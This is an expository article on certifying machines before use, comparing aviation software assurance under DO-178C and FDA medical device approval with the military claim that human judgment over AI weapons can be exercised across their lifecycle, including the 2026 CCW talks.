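# Aviation and Medical Device Certification as Models for Human Judgment in Military AI

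## Approving machines before use, and the military claim

Certification is an authority's formal finding, made before a product enters use, that the product meets stated requirements for stated conditions. A passenger aircraft needs certification before an airline may fly it, and most medical devices that carry more than a slight risk need it before a company may sell them. Armed forces make a related claim, the lifecycle claim, about weapons that contain artificial intelligence. They say that people exercise judgment over such a weapon when they design it, test it, write doctrine for it and authorize its deployment, as well as when they use it. Civil regulators have spent decades deciding in advance what a machine may do, so the military claim can be measured against their practice.

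The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in Europe. The central document is the type certificate, which the agency issues when it finds that a design meets the airworthiness rules for its category. The agency accepts flight software as part of the aircraft or of the equipment that runs it, rather than giving the software its own type certificate. An aircraft's type certificate includes operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights, and a pilot may not lawfully fly outside them except in an emergency. The manufacturer needs further approval for series production. Each airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the agency issues once satisfied that the airplane matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

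The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually seeks clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. For most devices in the highest class, the maker must obtain premarket approval, which the FDA grants only if scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Either decision lets the company market the device for its intended use, but does not bind physicians the way operating limitations bind pilots. A doctor may lawfully use a marketed device on a patient the approval does not cover, because the FDA regulates products and companies, not the practice of medicine.

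### The automated external defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of an airport or gym, lets a bystander treat a cardiac arrest. In many arrests the lower chambers of the heart quiver without pumping blood, a rhythm called ventricular fibrillation, and an electric shock can restore a working beat. But a shock doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity, and it can cause fibrillation in a heart that is beating normally. The rhythm therefore has to be read before each shock, which a clinician can do from a screen in a hospital and the automated defibrillator does with software.

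The bystander switches on the defibrillator and sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. A recorded voice tells everyone to stand clear while the software analyses several seconds of the heart's electrical signal. The software measures features such as the rate, amplitude and shape of the waves, and classifies the rhythm as "shock" or "no shock". If the result is "shock", the device charges. On a semi-automatic model, the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock. A fully automatic model delivers it after a warning. If the result is "no shock", the button on a typical public model has no effect, even if the bystander is sure the patient needs a shock.

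Engineers chose those features and thresholds long before the arrest, and they had to measure how often the result would be wrong. In 1997 an American Heart Association task force recommended that makers test their software on libraries of recorded rhythms that experts had labelled. The software should detect coarse ventricular fibrillation in more than 90 percent of at least 200 samples, and it should withhold the shock in more than 99 percent of at least 100 samples of normal rhythm. The task force made a moral judgment in setting these goals, since it tolerated missed fibrillation far more readily than a needless shock. The device can catch fibrillation it missed when it repeats the analysis a couple of minutes later. Since a 2015 order the FDA has required premarket approval for these devices, so its reviewers also judge the evidence.

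Nobody at the scene makes that trade-off. The bystander checks that the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally, places the pads, and keeps hands off the body. The check reduces errors in practice because it keeps the device away from most people whose hearts are beating normally. Human judgment still governs the shock, but the people who exercised most of it did so years earlier, using recordings to judge a class of rhythms without seeing this patient.

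### The lifecycle claim in its holders' words

The main forum for the military version of this idea is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the talks began in 2014, and an expert group open to all parties, the GGE on LAWS, took the lead in 2017. The group's December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text*, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

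In 2019 the treaty's parties adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and it adds: "This should be considered across the entire life cycle of the weapons system." Another is about human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle". Article 36 (2019), a British organization that campaigns on weapons law, pointed out that the paragraph on interaction was the only addition to the list the group had finished in 2018. So the states deliberately added the idea that interaction need not happen at the moment of attack, but they did not specify how much of it could happen at other stages.

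The United States set out its view in an August 2018 paper to the expert group on human-machine interaction. The paper's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase requires human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not manual control of the weapon. The US paper also gave an example that shows why having a person at the trigger is not enough. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends exercises little judgment, if any.

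Britain's 2018 paper *Human Machine Touchpoints* placed human control at points throughout a weapon's development and the targeting cycle, the sequence in which a force finds, checks and attacks a target. A later UK government statement to the group described accountability measures running from the concept for a weapon through development, legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy it under rules of engagement. It also called the ability to exercise human judgment over a system's outcomes essential. In a letter of January 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) went further and promised that "no UK weapons systems will be capable of attacking targets" without human control. How reassuring that promise is depends on the stage at which people exercise control. In its *Letter to the UK government*, the campaign group Article 36 worried that control, as Britain conceived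 it, might "disproportionally focus on the early stages of weapon systems' research and development".

Australia's 2019 paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes control as the sum of many layers, including law, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and review after an operation, so that control doesn't rest on any single layer. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, an account of a session of the group, reports this approach alongside a position under which the person who plans the operation and develops the scenarios for the weapon's use decides whether and how to use it. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) found a gap in the wider debate that the Australian approach was meant to bridge. States have principles and engineers have performance metrics, but there is generally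 no policy that sets the legal standard the metrics have to meet. The defibrillator's 90 and 99 percent are the kind of figures that would fill this gap.

Engineers have drawn up a version too. In 2024 a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of the world's largest society of electrical engineers, published a framework for human decisions through the lifecycle of autonomous and intelligent systems in defense. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe its structure: nine stages from inception to decommissioning, and five activities that recur throughout. These are

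- the evaluation of legal, ethical and policy concerns;
- transfers of responsibility, accountability and knowledge;
- training, education and the fit between people and system;
- testing, monitoring, updates and maintenance;
- risk assessment.

Under this scheme, testing continues after the weapon enters service, whereas a simple reading of certification would require only one approval before use. Assaad and Dorsey condense the nine stages to four (plan, design, develop, deploy) and attach legal duties to each. They insist that AI may support a military decision but cannot replace human judgment in it. The state papers tend to leave that question open.

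### The 2026 Review Conference

The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, a specification of how people exercise them, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's lifecycle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had commented on the draft in August, judging in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the elements captured much of what the group had discussed.

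The states that joined the consensus interpreted it differently. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Austria replied, in effect, that humans must always remain in control and that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Its delegate also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

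The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva for a week and closed on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to making it binding. The treaty's bodies decide by consensus, so any state can block a stronger text. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

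Under the new mandate, the expert group will develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. As these outlets describe it, the mandate sets a timetable but leaves each government to decide how much judgment must remain with the person who uses the weapon.

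### Replacing judgment at use, or adding to it

The term "lifecycle" is used for two different claims about human judgment. The strong claim is that earlier judgment can replace judgment at each use, so no person needs to assess the particular attack if designers, testers and commanders have done their work well. The weak claim is that the operator still has to judge each attack, but earlier judgment helps by making the weapon more predictable and the operator better informed.

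Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, rejects the strong form, the view that an engineer exercises a degree of human control by coding a targeting element during development, after which the weapon makes the individual decisions in battle. The engineer Mary Cummings has defended a similar view, proposing "meaningful human certification" in place of "meaningful human control". The British statements are closer to the weak form. The American position is harder to classify because of the word "use".

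Suppose a commander launches a drone to search ten square kilometres for two hours and attack any air-defence radar of a given type. Engineers defined the radar's signature, and testers measured how often the software mistook something else for it. The commander judged the area, the hours and the likely presence of civilians. Nobody judged the particular radar, which may stand beside a clinic. This case fits the weak form if "use" means the launch, which a human judged, and the strong form if "use" means the strike, where earlier judgment replaced judgment at use. A government that endorses human judgment over the use of force could mean either.

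The expert group came close to this distinction in September, when its chair explained how to read the characterization of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that attacks a specific group of targets falls outside the characterization only if the personnel planning or carrying out the attack determined that group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If people name a category and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the weapon counts as autonomous, as the drone in the example would. This classifies the weapon but does not establish whether it was enough for the commander to judge the category.

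There is a serious case for the strong form. Defibrillators already work this way, and few people would want a bystander to overrule the software. Having a human present at the moment of decision can also add very little, as the US government concedes with its example of a reflexive button-press. And the machine may do better than a person. In another 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that automated functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

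Most of the objections concern what nobody can know in advance. A working paper that the United Nations (2019) circulated to the expert group warns that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable because they interact with their surroundings, and that machine learning adds to this. Limits on task, time and area only partly reduce the unpredictability. The paper therefore treats live supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon as absolute minimum requirements, but warns that even well-designed intervention is "no panacea". Assaad and Dorsey add that no dataset is likely to capture a battlefield completely. They also doubt that engineers can build in the proportionality assessment, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. Unlike ventricular fibrillation, which a defibrillator can detect from the signal at its pads, the military advantage of destroying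 a particular radar at a particular time cannot be determined by observing the radar.

Holland Michel raises a different kind of objection, which also applies to the weak form. He argues that a user can have every mechanism of control, including a kill switch, and be under no immediate obligation to use any of them. He wants "mindful" control, with a user who is present and deliberating, and suggests interfaces that make the user check other sources for civilians before approving an attack. He sees it as an advantage that nobody can rush mindfulness, but that would be a defect for a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile.

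The strong form looks most plausible where a machine has to recognize something stable and measurable, testers can sample the conditions it will meet, and little else matters to the decision to act. The defibrillator meets all three conditions. The ship's gun comes fairly close over open water, but a weapon that selects people in a city is far from meeting them. The weak form is a more modest claim, and civil practice already resembles it, since certified aircraft have pilots and clinicians use most approved devices. But it is useful only if the earlier work was good and people actually exercise judgment later, and a government can claim both when neither is true.

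### Six questions

Aviation, medicine and the armed forces can each answer the same six questions about a machine that people approve before its use.

1. What evidence was required? The defibrillator's makers had labelled recordings and target error rates. A weapon's testers need some equivalent, and someone has to say what score is good enough.
2. For which conditions does the approval hold? An airplane has its speeds and weights, a device its patients, and a weapon would need its targets, terrain and civilian surroundings.
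3. What happens after a change? New software can turn an approved machine into one that nobody has examined.
4. What is learned from failures? This depends on whether anyone must report them, and on who can then order a correction.
5. Who decided? The maker, an outside regulator and the future user have different reasons to say yes.
6. What is left to the user? For the bystander with a defibrillator it is the pads, the warning to stand clear and perhaps a button. For a commander it could be anything from the choice of each target to the choice of an area and a time limit.

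## How flight software is assured under DO-178C

Aviation authorities accept most airliner software on the basis of DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*). RTCA, a private American standards body, completed it in 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first version dates from 1982, and DO-178C is a fairly light revision of the 1992 edition, DO-178B.

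EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though companies may propose another. Under this guidance, a company that chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level. An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, such as source code that complies with the requirements. The developer has more freedom over how to achieve it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard, treats the activities DO-178C describes as suggestions, because a company may adopt others if the authority agrees.

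### From the effect of a failure to a level

The process starts with the aircraft rather than the software. Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule for the systems of large airplanes, failures with worse effects must be less likely. Safety engineers list the ways each function can fail and classify each failure by its effect. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the airplane and kill most people aboard, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one failure per billion flight hours.

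The figure of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure comes from rough arithmetic. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

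Software that could cause or contribute to a failure has a design assurance level (DAL) based on the class of that failure, and the DAL determines how many objectives the software must meet. Some objectives must be met with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Objectives | With independence |
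|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew barely able to cope | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much heavier workload | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin, inconvenience | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 | 0 |

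Counts of the objectives that require independence differ. *DO-178C Guidance*, published by the testing-tool maker Rapita Systems, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more at each level than the lower count of 30, 18, 5 and 2. The extra three may be the objectives for dealing with the certification authority, since there are three of these and they are the same at all four levels. The lower count fits the reconstruction by Holloway and Graydon, who list thirteen verification objectives that need independence at level B. The other five of the 18 at that level concern quality assurance.

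Independence is a weaker condition than it may sound. According to the official explanation, as summarized in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper by LDRA, another toolmaker, a different person or a suitable tool must do the check, but that person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. Programmers may write tests for the high-level requirements behind their own code, but not for the low-level ones.

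The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, where developers first have to write detailed low-level requirements and check the source code against them. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires independence for twelve more objectives than level B does.

The permitted probabilities apply to the failure of a whole function, including its sensors, wiring, computers and backups. Engineers can estimate how often the hardware will fail from the failure rates of its components. They assign the software a level instead of estimating its failure rate.

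### Following one requirement

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing. They reduce the wings' lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway so the brakes can grip. Suppose the system requirement is that they rise automatically at touchdown and never in flight. The airplane would need more runway if they stayed down on landing, and it could fall back to the ground if they rose just after takeoff. The worst effect determines the software's level, which here is A.

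Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement that the software must raise the spoilers when the pilots have armed them and the airplane is on the ground. The airplane counts as on the ground when both main landing-gear legs are compressed or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. Low-level requirements then give programmers enough detail to write the code. They specify how often the software reads the sensors, how many consecutive readings must agree and what happens if a signal disappears.

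Some of these details don't come from any higher requirement. An engineer may require several matching readings because the sensors are noisy, which would delay the spoilers slightly on every landing. Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the safety engineers because even a small addition can create a hazard.

Reviewers check the results of each step against the step before. They ask whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, whether they are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and whether the aircraft's computer can carry them out. They ask similar questions about the low-level requirements and the source code. A compiler then turns the source code into machine instructions, which testers run on the target computer.

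Testers derive the tests from the requirements rather than the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that testers who start from the code tend to accept whatever it does as the expected result, and cannot discover a requirement that the programmer forgot. Testers also have to try abnormal inputs, such as those from a failed sensor.

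Written links, called traces, connect each requirement to the more detailed requirements below it, the code and the tests. An engineer can follow the traces down from a requirement to find any part that nobody implemented or tested, or up from a line of code to find out whether any requirement calls for it. Configuration management ties these records to the exact version of the software that will fly.

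### Structural coverage

A program can pass all its tests even if some of its code never ran. After running the requirements-based tests, engineers therefore measure how much of the code's structure they exercised. For level C, every statement must have run at least once. For level B, every decision must also have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D does not require structural coverage.

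The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilots have armed the spoilers, B that both legs are compressed and C that the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. Three conditions have eight possible combinations. A single test with all three true would run the statement that raises the spoilers, and a second test with all three false would satisfy the rule for level B. But these two tests would give the same results if the programmer had left out C altogether. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

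| Test | A: armed | B: legs compressed | C: wheels turning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | rise |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay down |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay down |
| 4 | true | false | true | rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ, so A can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

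A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for the spoilers but very large for the longest decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about four-fifths of the logical expressions in five level A units from two airplane models had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At a hundred tests per second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

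Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests in the table still give the right answer, and they achieve full MC/DC of the wrong code. The two versions differ only when the spoilers are not armed and the wheels are turning fast, as they are just after takeoff. The faulty code would then raise the spoilers. A tester could catch this by replacing test 2 with one where only C is true, which also satisfies MC/DC. But the coverage figure is the same with either test, so a tester would choose this one because of the requirement "never in flight".

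Coverage is therefore a check on the tests. If some code did not run during testing, the engineers must find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there.

### Why nobody measures the failure rate

None of the 71 objectives requires a developer to measure how often the software fails. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, also applies DO-178C. One reason for not measuring failure rates, according to its *Aviation Software*, is that engineers cannot express software risk as a likelihood, because software that fails under particular inputs or conditions will fail every time they recur. Engineers therefore identify the worst credible failure and set the DAL from that.

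This explanation is incomplete because software failures do have a rate. A fault may cause a failure every time a rare combination of signals occurs, but those signals arrive unpredictably over many flights. The stronger explanation is that the rate is too low to measure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London.

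Suppose software fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A failure-free test is good evidence that the true rate is below r if such a test would have been very unlikely at a rate of r. For a confidence level C, that probability should be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives

e^(−rt) = 1 − C, and therefore t = −ln(1 − C) / r.

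To show with 95 percent confidence that a program's failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would have to test it for about 3 billion hours without a failure (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3, divided by 10⁻⁹), or some 340,000 years. A thousand computers testing in parallel would need 340 years. If the program failed and the engineers corrected the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start again. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those of real flights.

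Littlewood and Strigini found much the same limit by asking what a person should believe after a failure-free test. Someone who started with no opinion about the software and saw it run for t hours without failure can give it only about even odds of running another t hours without failure. To expect a billion hours without failure, this person needs either a test of about that length or other strong reasons for confidence.

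Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not avoid the testing needed to show a very low failure rate by having several teams write separate versions of a program and letting the computers vote. Engineers could multiply the versions' modest failure rates to get a tiny one only if the versions failed independently. Experiments had found that separate teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence at the necessary level would take just as much testing.

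The argument applies only to extreme reliability targets. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred units could complete in four months. If a commander could tolerate a weapon misidentifying one object in a hundred, about 300 trials without an error would support that rate at 95 percent confidence, though the main difficulty would be making the trials resemble the battlefield.

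Since nobody can measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, authorities rely on evidence that people worked carefully. Holloway and Graydon find that DO-178C's main argument is about correctness rather than safety. If the requirements cover everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough, so the software engineers only need to show that it does. A separate safety process has to get the requirements right. If it doesn't, a developer who follows DO-178C will still implement them as written. None of the standard's objectives directly requires proof that the software requirements are complete.

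### The accident record

The main evidence that this process works is its service record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has pointed out that in decades of computer-controlled flight, investigators had not traced any fatal airliner crash to software that failed to implement its requirements.

The record is weaker for the requirements themselves. The spoiler logic above is a simplified version of the logic on the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. The airplane landed in a crosswind on a wet runway, right wheels first. For about nine seconds, the left leg was not compressed and the wheels were sliding on water rather than spinning up. Neither condition for "on the ground" was met, so the spoilers stayed down, as required. Two people died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in a changing wind, but also described the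 delay this design caused. More tests of the code against its requirements would not have helped, either here or with MCAS, the flight-control software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Other cases caused no deaths. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because a software error had let a computer use an accelerometer that it had already identified as faulty. In 2008 an Airbus A330 on its way to Perth twice pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent brief false readings, or spikes. The flight-control computers had a rule for ignoring spikes, but it failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. By the formula above, even 28 million hours with no event would not have supported a claim of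 a rate lower than about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Flight software also depends on the data loaded with it. An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville during a test flight in 2015, killing four people. According to reports at the time, someone had accidentally erased calibration data for three of its four engines while installing their software. DO-178C has objectives for developing such data files, but these cannot prevent a mistake on the assembly line.

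Rushby also cautions that nobody knows which part of the process produces the good part of the record. The cause could be the objectives, the experience of the engineers who carry them out, cautious designs that change little between airplanes, or the backups and pilots that catch errors. There is no comparable fleet with software written another way. Holloway and Graydon report that members of the committee that wrote the standard generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective begins at one level rather than another.

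For this reason, a military programme that wanted the benefits of DO-178C at a lower cost would have no good way of knowing which parts it could leave out.

### Components that learn from data

The method also requires people to write down what each part of the program should do. A neural network that finds aircraft in camera images has requirements for its results, but no programmer writes the rules that produce them. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the outputs match labelled examples. A reviewer cannot connect a given weight to a requirement, or tell by reading the weights whether they are right.

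Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it whether the training went well or badly. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, describes the network's dependence on data as a challenge to conventional certification and finds that military aviation is behind civil aviation in responding to it.

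Civil aviation's response to machine learning is called learning assurance. Engineers often draw the ordinary development process as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and industry have proposed a W, made of two Vs. In the first, developers write requirements for the learned component, collect and check the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they put the trained model on the aircraft's computer and verify the result.

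In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, three Airbus engineers (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) work through a hypothetical network that helps a tanker aircraft find the F-15 or F-16 it is about to refuel. One system requirement is that the network work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. They then require each condition to make up a quarter of the images in the training set and in most of the test sets. Tracing the requirement therefore leads to a set of images, instead of the lines of code it would lead to in conventional software. Real flight-test images don't cover all the conditions of use (the operational design domain), so the engineers add synthetic ones.

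The example also shows that a trace can be complete while the data has gaps. Another requirement is that developers sort the images into the four lighting conditions by average brightness. That may separate dark images from bright ones, but it's hard to see how it would distinguish a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon. One of the four conditions could be missing from the data even with every link in place.

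Regulators are still developing the rules for this:

- SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still forthcoming when de Cacqueray and colleagues described it in 2025. Its first version concentrates on supervised learning done offline, so the component does not go on learning in flight.
- EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal consists of detailed specifications and guidance rather than binding law, and a second step is to adapt the rules for particular areas of aviation.
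- The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems whose learning is finished from systems that continue to learn in service. It sets out principles and plans, and does not give companies a list of objectives to meet.

European military aircraft fall outside EASA's legislation, so each country would have to adopt or adapt these rules for itself.

Learning assurance gives reviewers something to inspect, but it relies more on measured performance than DO-178C does, because nobody can check the learned rules one at a time. The limit on testing therefore matters more. The Airbus engineers assigned their refuelling network level D, where the worst effect of a failure is minor and DO-178C requires no structural coverage. For a more dangerous function, designers can surround the network with conventional software that checks its outputs and takes over if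 they leave a safe range. This works only if someone can define the safe range in advance.

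## How medical devices are cleared and approved

A screening test can be useful even if it is wrong one time in ten, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate that high. Medical regulators can therefore ask for direct evidence of how often a product fails, which nobody can supply for the most critical flight software. But the FDA asks only some companies for this evidence, because its requirements depend on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

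### Three classes and three routes

The FDA has assigned about 1,700 types of device to three classes. Class I contains the least risky, such as bandages and tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which are rules on registration, labelling and manufacturing quality, but most can start selling without a review. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and most software that reads medical images, must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. These can include performance standards, patient registries and particular kinds of test data. Class III is mainly for devices that sustain life or may present an unreasonable risk, when general and special controls can't give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Some software that only supports a clinician's decision falls outside device review.

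Most class II devices are cleared through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the law. The company names a predicate, the marketed device to which it claims substantial equivalence. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence is usually laboratory measurements, software tests and, for programs that read images, a test on stored images. Reviewers can ask for a trial on patients, but the law does not require one.

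A new type of device has no predicate, and by law it starts in class III even if it is fairly harmless. The De Novo route lets the maker ask the FDA to move it to class I or II. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For a diagnostic device, this often means a clinical study. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new classification with its own controls, and competitors can then use the device as a predicate for their own.

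Premarket approval is the most demanding route, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. The FDA considers the intended patients, the conditions of use and the device's reliability, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable harm. Companies usually need clinical trials, although the regulation also allows weaker evidence, such as well-documented case histories. The FDA judges the new device on its own merits rather than by comparison with an older one. In a 1996 judgment, the US Supreme Court put the average FDA review at 1,200 hours for a premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k).

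### Design controls, risk and software

The FDA also regulates how companies design their devices. In 1990, Congress gave it the power to require design controls, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls (FDA, 2024). A revision of the rules took effect on 2 February 2026 and replaced most of the FDA's own text with an international standard, ISO 13485. Under the *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR), design controls apply to all class II and III devices and to a few class I devices, including any automated with software. If a company breaks the rule, its device is legally "adulterated", even if it works as intended.

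Suppose a company is designing a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Nurses need to know when air enters the tube, so the engineers write a requirement for an alarm of a certain loudness to sound within a certain time. They design a sensor, a circuit and code to meet it. Verification means measuring the alarm's loudness and delay. Validation means finding out whether nurses in a noisy ward notice the alarm and know what to do. If they mistake it for another machine's alarm, the requirement is wrong even though the design meets it. DO-178C leaves that kind of error to a separate safety process.

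The company must also review the design at planned stages and record each change. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar", but adds that inspectors can now read a company's internal audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rule. The new rule also differs in specifically requiring risk management, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that the old rule covered risk management in one clause and that the new one builds it in throughout.

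Most companies manage risk under another standard, ISO 14971. They list the hazards, work out how each could hurt someone, and estimate how severe and how probable the harm is. For example, a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 into the pump could kill the patient. The standard says the company should first try to remove the danger through the design, such as by making the pump unable to run at a fatal rate. If that isn't possible, the company should add a protective measure such as an alarm, and rely on a warning in the manual only as a last resort. The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit, so each company sets its own criteria, whereas aviation regulators hold every manufacturer to the same target.

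A third standard, IEC 62304, covers the software. Like DO-178C, it grades software by the harm a failure could cause, but its class A is the least severe level rather than the most severe. Class A software cannot cause unacceptable harm, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could kill or seriously injure someone. To assign a class, engineers assume the software will fail and work out what would happen, taking into account any protection outside the software. The pump's dosing program would be in class C, but a separate mechanical limit on the flow might move it to a lower class. All three classes need written requirements. Class B also needs an architecture and checks on individual units of code, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. The standard has no equivalent of the MC/DC coverage that DO-178C requires at level A.

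ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 are voluntary in the United States. The FDA recognizes them, and a company that follows them can more easily explain its work to reviewers.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx, a company in Iowa, designed IDx-DR to let ordinary clinics do the screening. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks image quality, several others look for signs such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and a final one combines their findings. If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient should come back in a year.

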